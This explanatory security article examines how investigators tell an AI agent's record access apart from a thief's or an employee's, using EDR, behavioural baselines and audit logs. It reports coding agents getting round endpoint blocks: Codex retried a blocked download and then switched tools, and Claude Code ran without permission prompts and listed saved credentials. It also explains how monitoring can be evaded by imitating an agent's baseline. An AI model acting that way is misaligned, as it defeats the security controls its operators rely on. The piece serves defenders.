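One rule produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. It blocks processes that use a Windows encryption service to unlock credentials saved in a browser. In Sophos's example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was using an add-on called GStack to operate a web browser. The add-on started a chain of helper programs that ended in PowerShell decrypting browser data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, since the agent was automating a browser session, but thinks it was appropriate for the rule to fire.

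In a second credential case, which is harder to dismiss, Claude closed several browser processes and ran a Python script that opened the browser's credential stores. In the same process tree, a command listed the credentials saved in Windows. Someone had started the agent with an option that skips its requests for permission. Sophos doesn't declare the case harmless, and says the credential listing alone would have been enough for one of its analysts to call the customer.

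In the most instructive example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried to download the Python installer with a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked the attempt at 06:47:35. A second later Codex tried again, saving to a different location, and Sophos blocked that too. Ten minutes later it tried several more variations, then switched to another built-in Windows tool, which a different rule blocked. The installer was hosted on Python's official website, so the agent's goal was innocent throughout.

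Defenders have long treated that kind of switching as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple malicious script stops when it fails, while a person tries something else. Sophos calls the behaviour "exactly what separates an active adversary from a dumb script" and says harmless agents now do it routinely. An investigator who sees persistence after a block can therefore conclude that something adaptive was at work, but can no longer conclude that it was probably a person.

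Old rules also caught agents for superficial reasons. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule for malicious PowerShell that disguised itself by assembling text in a particular way. Agents now happen to write PowerShell in a similar style, and Sophos has narrowed the rule. In another case, the coding agent Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder. The file's name suggested a conversion utility, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm its purpose.

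None of these percentages is a false-alarm rate. The 56.2% would be the same whether blocking rules had fired on 500 machines (281 of them for credential access) or 5,000 (2,810). Calculating a false-alarm rate would require the total number of harmless agent actions and the number that triggered a rule, and Sophos published neither. It describes the data as a first, short look and says that the shift in what counts as normal isn't large yet. The study does show that harmless agents produce some of the specific behaviours that investigators used to find most incriminating.

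### Two hunts and one agent session

A case from July 2026 had a much fuller device record but still ended without a verdict. On 23 July, Elastic, which makes security software, was searching customer data for signs of intrusion. One search began with an internet domain with a poor reputation on VirusTotal, which collects results from many security products. Another began with a group of endpoint alerts, including one for an AI tool that had set up a program to keep running after a restart. Both searches led to the same Claude Code session on the same Mac.

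Elastic reconstructed what the session had done.

1. Claude Code ran with an option that reduced the number of times it had to ask for human approval.
2. A shell under it repeatedly checked a web address until the login page responded. It then logged in, with the username and password visible in the command, and downloaded a summary of spending figures.
3. The session opened a tunnel, which makes a program on a laptop reachable from the internet. The laptop connects outward to a tunnelling service and the service supplies a public address, so nobody has to open the firewall to incoming traffic.
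4. It installed LaunchAgents, small files that tell macOS to start programs automatically. They kept the tunnel alive and ran a regular check that the public link still worked.

The same Mac had been producing warnings since 20 July, when Elastic's software flagged tunnelling and private-network programs as malicious files. On 22 July the number of processes started by AI tools jumped.

This looks a lot like an intruder setting up a way back in. The repeated checking resembles malware contacting its operator, and some status messages were in Russian. But every step also fits a developer who had asked the agent to put a private dashboard online and keep it there. The tunnelling services are free and popular with both developers and criminals. Elastic found that the reputation warnings weren't enough to establish which explanation was right, and it left both open.

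The two searches started from different clues, but the clues came from one session. Finding that session twice made the reconstruction more complete, but it was not independent confirmation and did not make an attack more likely. The Mac's owner could probably have said in a minute whether anyone had asked for a public dashboard.

Elastic also found a command that reads Claude Code's own access token from the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords, and prints it as text. The product's documentation describes this as normal behaviour, although it looks like token theft. A thief could use the same command, so an investigator has to check what ran it and where the output went.

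On another computer, a Cursor session tried to extract decrypted contents of the Keychain and filter them for access tokens, including those for the agent's connections to outside tools, but endpoint controls blocked it. An agent might do that because it lacked a password it needed for its task or because it was following planted instructions, and the blocked command alone wouldn't show which.

### Agents that use the mouse and keyboard

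The coding agents in these cases start shells directly, so their names appear in the process tree above the commands they run. An agent that controls the desktop can be harder to spot. The *i³ Threat Advisory* from DTEX, which sells insider-threat monitoring, describes a test of an open-source agent from OthersideAI that simulates mouse clicks and typing. The agent opened programs such as Notepad and entered text. In the records, Notepad had the same parent process as when a person opens it.

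The agent clicks on things just as a person would, so Windows starts the program in the usual way. DTEX found the sign of the agent in a different branch of the process tree, where a process named "operate" started a Python process. The activity between the start and end of that run was the agent's. The user couldn't do other work on the computer during the run, except where the agent's design allowed it, for example to solve a CAPTCHA.

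If the analyst's reads came from her browser, an investigator should list everything that was running at the time and look for a program able to control the mouse and keyboard. An investigator who checked only what started the browser might conclude that she was at her desk at 02:10. The name "operate" is specific to the one product DTEX tested, so the search has to cover whichever desktop agents the company's staff use.

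### Should known agents be exempt?

Every harmless alert takes up somebody's time, which creates pressure to exempt approved agents. Security teams can do this with an exclusion, a setting that makes EDR ignore matches from a chosen program and sometimes from everything that program starts. Coding agents start shells constantly, and an analyst who has closed fifty harmless alerts in a morning may close the fifty-first without reading it. Blocks also interrupt developers who are doing approved work with approved software. Intezer's finding that most agent-triggered alerts were noise makes an exclusion look even less risky.

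A hijacked agent is still the approved program, with the same publisher's signature, running under the same account on the same computer. An exclusion that suppresses alerts about the agent's normal activity therefore also suppresses them in the rare case of a real attack. If the exclusion extends to everything the agent starts, it also covers any malicious package the agent installs. An intruder who gets onto the laptop wouldn't need his own malware, since he could give instructions to the exempt agent.

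Elastic therefore advises against automatically closing alerts about tunnels, exposed passwords or self-starting programs just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process tree. It treats routine alerts, such as a record that an AI tool started a shell, as background until something more serious appears in the same session.

Sophos says some rules need adjusting for known agents, as the one about PowerShell formatting did, because the behavior they detect isn't dangerous in itself. Other rules should keep firing no matter who is acting, including those that detect decrypting browser passwords, listing stored credentials, writing to the startup folder and trying one download tool after another. These actions are risky even when a legitimate agent does them, since an agent that has read a password may then send it somewhere.

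This seems the better policy, although GStack's browser feature will keep triggering the password rule, and its users will have to find another way to log their agents in. The policy also does little to help the analyst's company. A hijacked agent could read 4,000 customer records through an approved connection without breaking any of these rules, because it wouldn't need to touch a startup folder or a password store.

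EDR vendors are also trying to give their products more information than the process tree provides. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, which introduced new features for Microsoft Defender, Shteinberg (2026) observed that local agents run as ordinary processes and give security staff little context. Defender can now list more than 20 kinds of agent on managed computers and show whether an agent is set to approve its own actions. For a few agents, it also uses hooks, which are points where the agent passes material to an outside program for checking. According to Microsoft, Defender scans the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool's response afterwards. When it detects prompt injection, it can block the action or let it continue and raise an alert.

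Hooks can reveal a hijacking that would leave the process tree unchanged. But the feature is still in preview, and its documentation lists only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as supported. It also looks for planted instructions, so it is unlikely to flag a request to copy the customer list when the analyst herself gives it to her agent.

### Giving the agent its own account on the computer

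Much of the confusion on the device arises because the agent runs under the employee's account. An operating system can avoid this by giving the agent its own account. Microsoft began previewing this in Windows in late 2025. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agents that work in a separate Windows session under a separate account. The stated goal is to let people distinguish an agent's actions from a user's. The setting was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on.

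Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes this as part of Microsoft Execution Containers, a broader system that limits the files and network destinations an agent can reach. The system's two main forms have quite different consequences for an investigator.

Process isolation runs the agent's code in a restricted process inside the user's own environment. This is quick and suits coding agents. Session isolation gives the agent a separate session, with its own desktop, clipboard and input devices, under a distinct account. Windows attributes everything that happens in the session to that account. The account can be local to the computer or an Entra identity.

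Session isolation would make the analyst's case much easier to investigate. If her renewals agent had its own session, EDR would record the process that contacted the database as running under the agent's account, and investigators wouldn't have to infer from process ancestry who was acting. Session isolation should also help with agents like those DTEX tested, because a click inside the agent's session starts a program under the agent's account.

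The containers became generally available on 7 October 2026, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, but they don't yet let companies separate all agent activity from human activity. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* explains that a coding agent directed by a developer still runs in the developer's session, and describes tagging the agent's processes and tokens to show where they came from. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, said Windows would "soon" let Entra help distinguish agent activity from user activity. The separation is least complete for coding agents, which also provide the most public evidence of confusion. They caused the alerts in Sophos's study and Elastic's investigation.

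Process containers on Windows can report which resources an agent tried to reach, including attempts that Windows refused. That report would be useful evidence that an agent went beyond its task, but Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* notes that it is available only for these containers. Although an agent in a separate session has a clearer identity, investigators must rely on EDR and the ordinary Windows logs for it.

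The separation can also be incomplete. Agents often reach files and applications through MCP servers, small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. Microsoft runs suitably packaged servers under an agent account in a separate session, but it can't yet contain those packaged in another common format. Permission to read the user's files goes to the application that uses the servers, and all the servers it uses share that permission. If the analyst approves access for a calendar tool, a second tool in the same application gets it too, so her approval is weak evidence of which tool she had in mind.

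Isolation might fail outright. During the early preview, Microsoft warned developers that some of its policies were too permissive and that they shouldn't treat any of the container profiles as a security boundary. If an agent's code escaped into the employee's session, the log would show the code's later actions under the employee's name.

Even when the separation works, it applies only to the computer. If the agent's token identifies only the analyst, investigators have to match the database's log with the computer's records by time, pairing the reads that began at 02:10 with a connection from the agent's account at that time.

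### When the laptop has no record

This evidence exists only if the requests passed through the analyst's laptop. Many agents run on their provider's servers instead. She could type the job into a web page at 17:30 and shut the laptop, and the agent could start reading at 02:10 from a data centre. The laptop's record might contain only that afternoon's visit to the agent's website. DTEX can show what a user typed into such a site only if the company has turned on web traffic inspection.

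An outsider who uses a stolen token from his own computer leaves even less evidence on the analyst's laptop, because the laptop may not have visited any relevant site. EDR on the laptop can't record a connection between two machines that belong to other people.

Some remote agents do leave evidence on a device, but not on the analyst's own machine. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents runs each agent on a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres that the customer manages. The customer can monitor that computer as it would a laptop, but an investigator who checks only the analyst's machine will miss the evidence. On a single laptop, the evidence can similarly be inside a Linux container, a closed-off environment for running Linux programs, if the agent works there. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that Defender can now use an extended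 plug-in to record processes, files and connections in these containers and link them to the Windows computer.

An empty record can be informative if the sensor was working. Suppose the laptop was on, the sensor was reporting normally, and no process contacted the database between 02:10 and 02:30. The reads then almost certainly didn't come from a local agent, from malware on the laptop or from the analyst using that machine. They could have come from a cloud agent in any condition, from a thief elsewhere, or from the analyst on another device. If the sensor had stopped reporting at 01:50, the empty record would be much weaker evidence, because intruders try to disable EDR and laptops go to sleep.

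If the laptop's records show that it contacted the database at 02:10, a thief with only a copied token is unlikely to be responsible, but an intruder could still have controlled the laptop remotely. To check, the investigators would look for remote-access software and for unfamiliar connections into the laptop before the burst.

EDR records from before the night of the reads are also worth searching, because malware may have copied the analyst's session cookie or token from the laptop weeks earlier. EDR might have recorded the theft even though the cookie or token was later used elsewhere. Companies often keep these records for only a few weeks or months, so the search can come too late. Searching them also can't help if the thief took the token from a vendor's systems, as the Salesloft Drift intruders did.

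## Behavioural monitoring: judging the volume and pattern of record access

The customer database holds traces of the burst even if the analyst's laptop doesn't, because all 4,000 requests reached it. Behavioural monitoring compares activity like this with what the account, or a group of similar accounts, normally does. It can catch a thief who holds a valid token and breaks no access rule, since he may still behave differently from the token's owner. AI agents make the comparison harder, because an agent's activity can differ greatly from the analyst's even when it is doing exactly what she asked, and a thief who copies the agent's token can stay well within the agent's normal range of activity.

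### Building a baseline

Companies usually send their logs to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which stores them in one place and searches them for signs of trouble. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) explains that these systems rely mainly on rules, thresholds and signatures of known behaviour. A fixed threshold of 1,000 records a day would catch the analyst's burst, but it would also flag every large agent job and miss a colleague who normally reads five records a day and one day reads 900.

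A baseline gives each account its own threshold. The security team builds one in four steps.

1. Choose features, which are things the log lets you measure, such as records read per day or the share of reads outside working hours.
2. Collect past values of each feature, often over several weeks, for the account and for people in similar jobs. A new employee has no history, so at first the team has only the colleagues' values.
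3. Compute a typical value and a typical spread.
4. Score each new day by its distance from the typical value, measured in units of the spread.

The robust z-score is a common choice for the last step. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series*, a set of lecture notes, calls it the modified z-score and defines it as follows:

z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

x is the new count, and the median is the middle value of the past counts. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the past counts from that median. If the analyst read 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 records on five days, the median is 40. The distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 10. For bell-shaped data, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score, which counts standard deviations from the mean.

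With a median of 40 records a day and a median absolute deviation of 10, the burst of 4,000 records scores 0.6745 × (4,000 − 40) / 10, or about 267. A common alert threshold is 3.5, which the analyst would cross at 92 records in a day. But the formula uses only the count, so the score would be the same whether the analyst, her agent or a thief read the records. The score also isn't a probability of theft, and a burst that scores 267 isn't five times as suspicious as one that scores 53.

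The median and the MAD are better than the mean and the standard deviation here because one extreme day barely changes them. Suppose the last 20 working days include one day with a burst of 4,000 reads and 19 days with about 40 reads each. The mean rises to about 238 and the standard deviation to about 863, so a new burst of 2,000 reads gets a standard z-score of only about 2. The median stays near 40, and the robust score for the same burst is about 132.

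Normal behaviour also depends on the calendar. The lecture notes give the example of 75°F, which is an unremarkable temperature over a whole year but odd in January, and advise computing separate scores for each season. A sales team might want a separate baseline for the end of each quarter, when many renewals are due, but with only four quarter-ends a year it would have little data to build one from.

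If an agent on a fixed schedule reads exactly 3,800 records on most nights, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero, a problem that rarely arises with people. The team then has to set a minimum spread by hand, and the alert's sensitivity depends on that choice.

### The same burst against the agent's own baseline

Suppose the company keeps a separate baseline for the analyst's renewals agent, with a median of 3,800 records a day and a MAD of 400. The 4,000 reads that night now score 0.6745 × (4,000 − 3,800) / 400, or about 0.34, which is ordinary for the agent.

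| Records read in a day | Score on the analyst's baseline | Score on the agent's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.3 | −6.3 |
| 90 | 3.4 | −6.3 |
| 4,000 | 267 | 0.34 |
| 5,800 | 389 | 3.4 |

A thief who uses the agent's token to read 4,000 records also scores 0.34. If he reads 2,000 records on the same night that the agent reads its usual 3,800, the total scores about 3.4, which is still under the threshold.

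Separate baselines still make some thefts much slower. A thief using the analyst's own session could add about 50 reads a day to her usual 40 without triggering an alert, so copying 4,000 records would take him 80 days. With the agent's token, he could copy them in one night. The agent's token is therefore more useful to steal, and volume monitoring protects it less.

The company can keep two baselines only if the log distinguishes the agent from the analyst. If the agent works under her account every night, the account's median is about 3,840, and the agent's activity hides her own habits. Someone who copied 300 extra records by hand would raise the score by about 0.5.

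A misleading account name can make a baseline useless. A flaw in ServiceNow's software, which many companies use to handle internal requests, let people query customers' data without signing in. The software logged these queries under a Guest account because it had no credential to record. In SC Media's *ServiceNow says security researchers, not hackers, accessed data*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said the entries looked like routine low-privilege activity and that reviewers would scroll past them. ServiceNow attributed the activity it had found to security researchers and customers' own research.

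### Whether the reader had a reason to open the record

Hospitals have studied this problem for longer than most businesses, because staff sometimes look up the records of neighbours, colleagues or celebrities. Volume is almost useless for detecting that kind of misuse. If a clerk who normally reads 40 records also reads a singer's record, the score is 0.07. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) explains that hospitals typically grant broad access because care is complex and urgent, then raise alerts on suspicious events and audit some of the alerts afterwards.

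Whether an employee had any connection with the patient is a better test than how many records the employee opened. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), by Fabbri and LeFevre, describes a way to find that connection in the hospital's other data. An explanation is a chain of database entries that links the patient to the employee who opened the record, such as an appointment the patient had with that doctor. Software checks each access against a set of templates for these chains and sets aside any access that fits none of them. The templates accounted for over 94% of accesses, according to a later review, *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026).

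That figure measures how much access the method can explain, not the share of snooping it catches. A proper read can go unexplained when a nurse covers for a colleague and nobody updates the rota. The method can also explain an improper read, because a doctor who has an appointment with a patient may still open the file out of curiosity.

The number of accesses that templates leave unexplained can also be large. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) used logs from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, which recorded 48.6 million accesses over 28 workdays in 2017. In 79.5% of these, an employee was reopening a patient's record they had already opened that day. Excluding the repeats left about 356,000 pairings of an employee with a patient on an average day. If templates explained 94% of them, about 21,000 a day would remain. The Vanderbilt data can help rank these because they include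 both people's home addresses, the employee's department and whether the patient is also an employee. A shared address or workplace suggests a personal reason for looking.

The same idea works well for the analyst's 4,000 reads. The security team can compare the records with her assigned customers and the list of contracts due for renewal. If 3,950 of the records are for contracts due this quarter, the burst fits the job she says she gave the agent. If she asked about 60 customers and the account read the whole region, only 1.5% of the reads fit the task. That rules out an agent that stayed within its task, but an overreaching agent, a hijacked one or a thief could each have read the region.

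Record access that closely matches the task can still be malicious. The renewals list would be especially valuable to a competitor because it shows which customers could soon leave. An analyst about to change jobs could ask her agent for that list, and every record it read would fit the task.

### Which records, in what order, and where they went

The records an account reads can reveal what its user wanted. When an intruder broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications, in October 2026, he decrypted stored settings from about 100,000 customer workspaces, at most 1.85% of the total. Database logs contained queries that picked out settings whose names matched keys for AI services and favoured customers with many stored settings, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. This fits the estimated US$740,000 of unauthorised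 use that followed on the stolen keys. If the analyst's account had searched customer notes for the word "password", that would be more informative to investigators than the 4,000 reads, because a renewals report doesn't need passwords.

Reading in identifier order is a weaker sign. A program copying the whole database can request customer 10001, then 10002, and so on, while an agent working from a renewals list would skip most numbers. If 4,000 renewals were scattered at random among 100,000 customers, only about 4% of the renewals would be followed by another at the next number. A long unbroken run therefore suggests a sweep of the database, but an agent that reads a whole region and filters afterwards produces the same pattern, as does an ordinary export button.

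The team could also plant a decoy, a fictitious customer whose record no real task needs. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft found decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems. A proper renewals job would not read a decoy with no contract due, but a sweep of the customer database would. An overreaching agent would read the decoy as readily as a thief would, so the decoy tests whether the reader kept to the task but gives little evidence of who the reader was.

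A person's or agent's first use of a data source deserves attention. If the renewals agent has read only contracts for six months and opens the personnel table tonight, something has changed, even if it reads only ten rows. A sudden spread across systems also deserves attention. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked passwords and keys, advise looking for one source that signs in as several applications, or one application that requests tokens for several Azure services within a short time. Someone may have given the agent a new tool or job, which the company should be able to confirm.

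Evidence of what happened to the data after it was read can be even more useful. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that someone is preparing to take data out, including compressed archives, new folders to hold them, unusual growth in storage and attempts to send files outside. A renewals report in the sales team's usual folder would fit the analyst's assignment, but a compressed copy of 4,000 full records on an unknown file-sharing site would not.

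Agents complicate this test too, because many of them send everything they read to an outside AI service, where the language model runs. For these agents, a large transfer to that service at 02:15 is normal. But a thief or a dishonest employee can open an account with the same service, so the destination is reassuring only if the company can tell that the data went to its own account.

### Peer groups and sequences

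Comparing an account with similar accounts can reveal unusual behaviour that a comparison with its own history would miss. If the analyst has copied too many records every week for a year, that volume is normal for her but not for her colleagues. Job title is the obvious way to group people, but it can be too coarse. Chen and colleagues instead grouped hospital staff by the patients they had in common. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing*, they measured how much each user's access pattern differed from that of others who opened similar records.

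Menon and colleagues (2014) adapted collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films based on what similar viewers watched. Their system predicted which records an employee would access from what similar employees had accessed, then compared the prediction with the employee's actual accesses. The 2026 review of health-record monitoring says the approach showed promise for flagging outliers, but that the data came from one site and left out details such as the time of day.

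Fabbri and LeFevre note that such a detector doesn't clearly explain why it finds a user suspicious. They prefer explaining individual accesses when staff generally behave well but occasionally look up someone like Britney Spears. This matters in the analyst's case too, because an alert that her account doesn't resemble its peers gives the security team little to ask her about. They could ask more if the alert said that the account had opened the records of 240 customers who weren't hers and weren't due for renewal.

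Peer groups may be more useful for agents than for people. Suppose 20 analysts each have a copy of the renewals agent. If a vendor's update to the language model makes the agent read more records, all 20 copies should read more. An increase in only one copy probably has a local cause, such as a new task, a planted instruction in that analyst's customer messages or a stolen token. The comparison would mislead if an attacker had planted text in a document that all 20 copies read, because they could then all start reading more records.

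Sequence models use the order of actions, which health-record systems log in enough detail. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* reproduces log rows in which one health worker saves a patient's measurements, opens the list of visits, looks at orders and history, copies measurements forward and checks the medications within eight minutes. A model trained on such rows estimates how often each action follows another. If people open another record immediately after opening one only 10% of the time, ten such steps in a row have a probability of one in ten billion, assuming each step depends only on the one before.

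Newer versions use language models. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) describes LogGPT, which learns normal sequences of log entries and flags an entry that doesn't follow as expected. Such a model would quickly detect that the analyst hadn't made the 4,000 reads by hand, but their speed had already made that plain. The order of the entries is more useful once the model has learned the agent's usual routine. The renewals agent might always fetch the list of expiring contracts and then open each one. The intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce environment, by contrast, first listed the types of record and checked how many requests the system would allow. A legitimate agent might explore like that on its first night, but would have less reason to after a hundred nights of the same work.

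### Tests on hospital logs and the CERT data

Hospital research is the richest source of evidence on record access, but *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* reports that tests on real audit logs are rare, and that researchers haven't thoroughly examined baselines for each role or how models drift over time. Some studies simulate the data instead, such as *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, which built logs with 21 attributes, guided partly by Norwegian security requirements for health records.

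Some hospitals have connected models to live systems. *White paper on cybersecurity in the healthcare sector. The HEIR solution* (2023) describes a model trained on about 2.5 million anonymised entries covering 20 months. The entries included the user, the type of action and whether the person connected remotely. The model monitors the hospital's logs and notifies an administrator of suspicious behaviour. This shows that a hospital can run such a system, but not how many snoopers the system catches. The 2026 review found that early work lacked validated measures of success and concentrated on single providers.

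Research on insider threats in offices often uses the CERT datasets, released by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division. These contain synthetic logs of an imaginary company, with scenarios involving malicious employees added. Researchers can therefore check their results against a record of which activity was malicious, which real companies almost never have. However, the "normal" behaviour is only as varied as the software that generated it made it.

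Kausar and colleagues used part of release 4.2 of the CERT data, covering 252 users over 501 days. They combined logons, removable devices, files, web visits, emails and directory information into a daily summary for each user, including a score for how far the user departed from others in the same role. Their method requires several kinds of evidence to confirm an alert. It identified malicious users more accurately and with fewer false alarms than the simpler detectors they compared it with.

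None of those log streams records an AI agent's activity. The simulated period runs from January 2010 to May 2011, years before employees could hand a job to a language model. A good result on CERT is therefore evidence that a detector can find odd behaviour among simulated people. The same detector might mistake every legitimate agent for an attacker, and testing it on CERT wouldn't reveal the problem.

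The paper's most striking numbers come from a different test. In a simulated company with eight malicious insiders, the basic version scored 0.567 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses culprits or accuses innocent people. The full version scored 0.944, and confirmed false alarms fell from 33.7 per run to none, though confirmation took longer. But the simulated employees have goals and plans, and the simulation passes signals about their intentions to the detector. A real company has no log of the analyst's intentions. (The "agents" in the paper's title are these simulated employees, not AI agents.)

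The paper's definition of an insider is a further limit, because it includes a compromised account that looks the same as its legitimate user in the logs. That definition is sensible for finding dangerous accounts, but it means that even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the analyst or someone with her token had read the records.

Another team reported strong results on CERT release 6.2 with a fine-tuned language model, but Kausar and colleagues note that the scores aren't directly comparable because the release and the unit of evaluation differ. They also found that a classifier trained on Enron emails failed on those from another kind of workplace until they retrained it. Baselines learned at one company may similarly fail at another.

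A small laboratory test by Henshaw and Karmakar shows how much a purely statistical detector can miss. They ran 75 generated sign-in scenarios through OpenSearch, a widely used log-search system that can flag departures from past behaviour. It missed 74.5% of the anomalous scenarios. The published rates imply that it missed 38 of 51 anomalies and raised no false alarms on the 24 normal scenarios. It caught three of the 20 anomalies that were deliberately borderline.

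Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, missed only 11.8%. The comparison favours it somewhat, because it received a written description of each scenario and a list of seven behavioural cues, while OpenSearch received only numbers. The scenarios also involved sign-ins rather than record access. Even so, the test suggests that a lack of alerts offers little reassurance. An attacker who spreads out his activity or imitates normal use may never deviate enough to trigger one.

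### When the agent changes without an attacker

An agent's pattern of access can change overnight, while people's habits usually change slowly. Suppose the renewals agent normally reads 3,800 records, and the analyst adds an instruction to include customers who left last year. It now reads 7,600 and scores 6.4. If she instead asks it for a report on 60 customers, it scores −6.3, which is about as unusual in the other direction. The pattern might also change without anyone at the company changing anything, if a new version of the language model reads each customer's full history where the old one stopped at the latest contract.

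Researchers call such a change concept drift, meaning that the patterns a model learned no longer describe current behaviour. A baseline that updates itself will adapt to legitimate and malicious changes alike. With a window of the last 30 nights, the alerts for 7,600 reads would probably stop after a week or two, even if the extra 3,800 reads were a thief's. A slower update would keep the alerts going for longer in both cases, so the security team would spend more time investigating legitimate changes.

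Recording every change of task, instructions, tools and model version helps more than tuning the baseline window. The team can then check whether a jump in record access began with a known change, and keep a separate baseline for each regular job. However, a new job has no history to compare against, and the vendor may not announce every update. A thief may also happen to start on the night of an upgrade, and the team may then attribute the jump to the upgrade.

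Security vendors argue for using long histories to monitor agents. In *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect*, written for Exabeam, which sells behavioural monitoring, Willbanks (2026) argues that rules that examine single events or short periods can miss a risk that builds up across systems, because each of an agent's actions can look legitimate by itself. She recommends comparing each identity with its own history to find first-time actions, gradual drift and unusual sequences, and connecting the agent's behaviour with that of related people.

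Much of this is sound, because a first read of the personnel table is a better clue than the 4,000th read of a contract, and only a long history can show that it is the first. But Willbanks is a product marketer, and her article offers no test results. The hospital studies and the CERT tests don't supply them, since they measured people or simulated people. To show that long baselines work for agents, someone would have to follow real agents through task changes and model updates, add realistic thefts with copied tokens, and count both misses and false alarms. False alarms matter a great deal because very few unusual nights are real compromises.

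A longer history doesn't solve the problem of imitation either. If a thief runs the renewals agent's usual queries in their usual order, a year of history makes him look even more normal. Unusual tool calls within the agent's own run might still expose the thief or a hijacking of the agent, but the database's log doesn't contain those calls.

### How WorkOS noticed

In the WorkOS incident of October 2026, a security researcher's AI agent copied customer data from an internal application, and nothing checked how much the agent read. Sales and customer-facing staff used the application to look up accounts. It combined data from the company's customer relationship management (CRM) system, support system and customer conversations. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says the company had already moved most of its internal tools to a platform with stronger protections,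 but not this one.

WorkOS identified four gaps. The application's programming interface was open to the internet when it should have been reachable only internally. It accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own computers, which let the agent authenticate. It had no rate limit to cap how many requests a caller could make in a given time. The company's monitoring also didn't detect the activity soon enough.

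The timeline in the bulletin runs as follows.

- **25 October:** the agent first gained confirmed access to the interface.
- **30 October:** it sent rapid requests and retrieved records in bulk. After it had finished, an employee noticed unusually high usage of one of the connected systems. Staff traced the excess CRM queries back to the internal application and removed public access to it.
- **30–31 October:** WorkOS secured the application's authentication, replaced or revoked credentials for the connected services and restricted its other internal tools.
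- **2 November:** it published a first notice and began telling customers.
- **3–5 November:** the researcher came forward and told WorkOS that they had deleted the data.

The agent had entered one application, but the excess queries showed up in the CRM system connected to it. In the CRM system, they would have appeared to come from a tool that staff used every day. A baseline for that tool's usual number of queries could have triggered an alert during the download, whereas WorkOS relied on an employee noticing it afterwards. The alert would have shown only that the tool was making more queries than usual. Someone would still have had to trace the requests back to the open interface to find out who was behind them.

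A volume baseline might have detected nothing on 25 October, five days earlier, because the bulk retrieval hadn't started. A feature that flags first-time activity had a better chance. If nobody at WorkOS was using the development credential on the live application, a single successful request with it was an anomaly. An unfamiliar caller reaching an internal tool from the internet would have been another.

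A rate limit would have given the security team more time to respond, without anyone having to decide whether the reader was an agent or a thief. If the analyst's database had allowed only 60 reads a minute, her 4,000 reads would have taken 67 minutes instead of 20. The limit would also slow the legitimate renewals job, but at 02:10 that probably doesn't matter.

Before the researcher made contact, WorkOS had correctly identified the kind of tool being used against it. Its notice of 2 November, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), says its investigation had found an AI-assisted attack framework automating the reconnaissance and the attempts to break in. On that evidence, the natural explanation was that a criminal was using the tool. The exposed data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support discussions, all of which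 would have been useful to a thief.

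## Audit logs: separating the person from the agent in the record

The customer database's audit log should hold an entry for each of the 4,000 reads. How useful those entries are depends on which details the database records. Here are two invented entries for the same read.

```
Entry A
time      2026-11-18T02:14:31Z
user      analyst
action    read
object    customer 48213
result    success

Entry B
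time      2026-11-18T02:14:31Z
user      analyst
agent     renewals-agent
client    renewals-app
token     tok-7f31
session   ses-c204
task      q4-renewals
action    read
object    customer 48213
records   1
result    success
```

Entry A is the kind of line the security team started with. It shows that somebody used a valid credential for the analyst's account to retrieve one customer's record, which fits all five explanations. Entry B has six more fields, each of which narrows the possibilities a little.

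If the database copies the agent's name from a delegated token into the log, the name appears in the agent field. As long as only that agent has the token, this entry rules out both the analyst reading the record by hand and the company's other agents. The team could conclude less from an empty field, because the field is empty both when the analyst reads the record by hand and when an agent uses the analyst's logged-in session.

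The client is the application that obtained the token. It often matches the agent, but one application can run several agents. If the renewals agent's name appeared beside a client that had never run it before, the team should ask an administrator why.

The token field holds a label rather than the token itself, because otherwise anyone who can read the log could use the token. With the label, the team can separate the activity of two tokens used on the same night and compare the database's log with the agent's own record. If the agent's software recorded 3,700 reads with tok-7f31 and the database recorded 4,000, the team has to explain the other 300. A thief might have made them, or the agent might have retried failed requests without recording each attempt.

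The session field links the token to the sign-in it came from. If a thief had signed in with the analyst's password at 01:55, he would have started a new session, and the log would show that session on every read he made. The field would not reveal a thief who copied the agent's token, because his reads would appear under the original session.

The team can use the task label to look up the job and compare its customer list with the records the account read. This label is the best field for telling whether an agent stayed within its task, but its usefulness depends on who fills it in. If the agent supplies it, a hijacked agent will keep supplying the legitimate label, and a thief can copy it. A label that the identity provider puts inside the signed token is much harder to fake, though it still describes only the job somebody requested.

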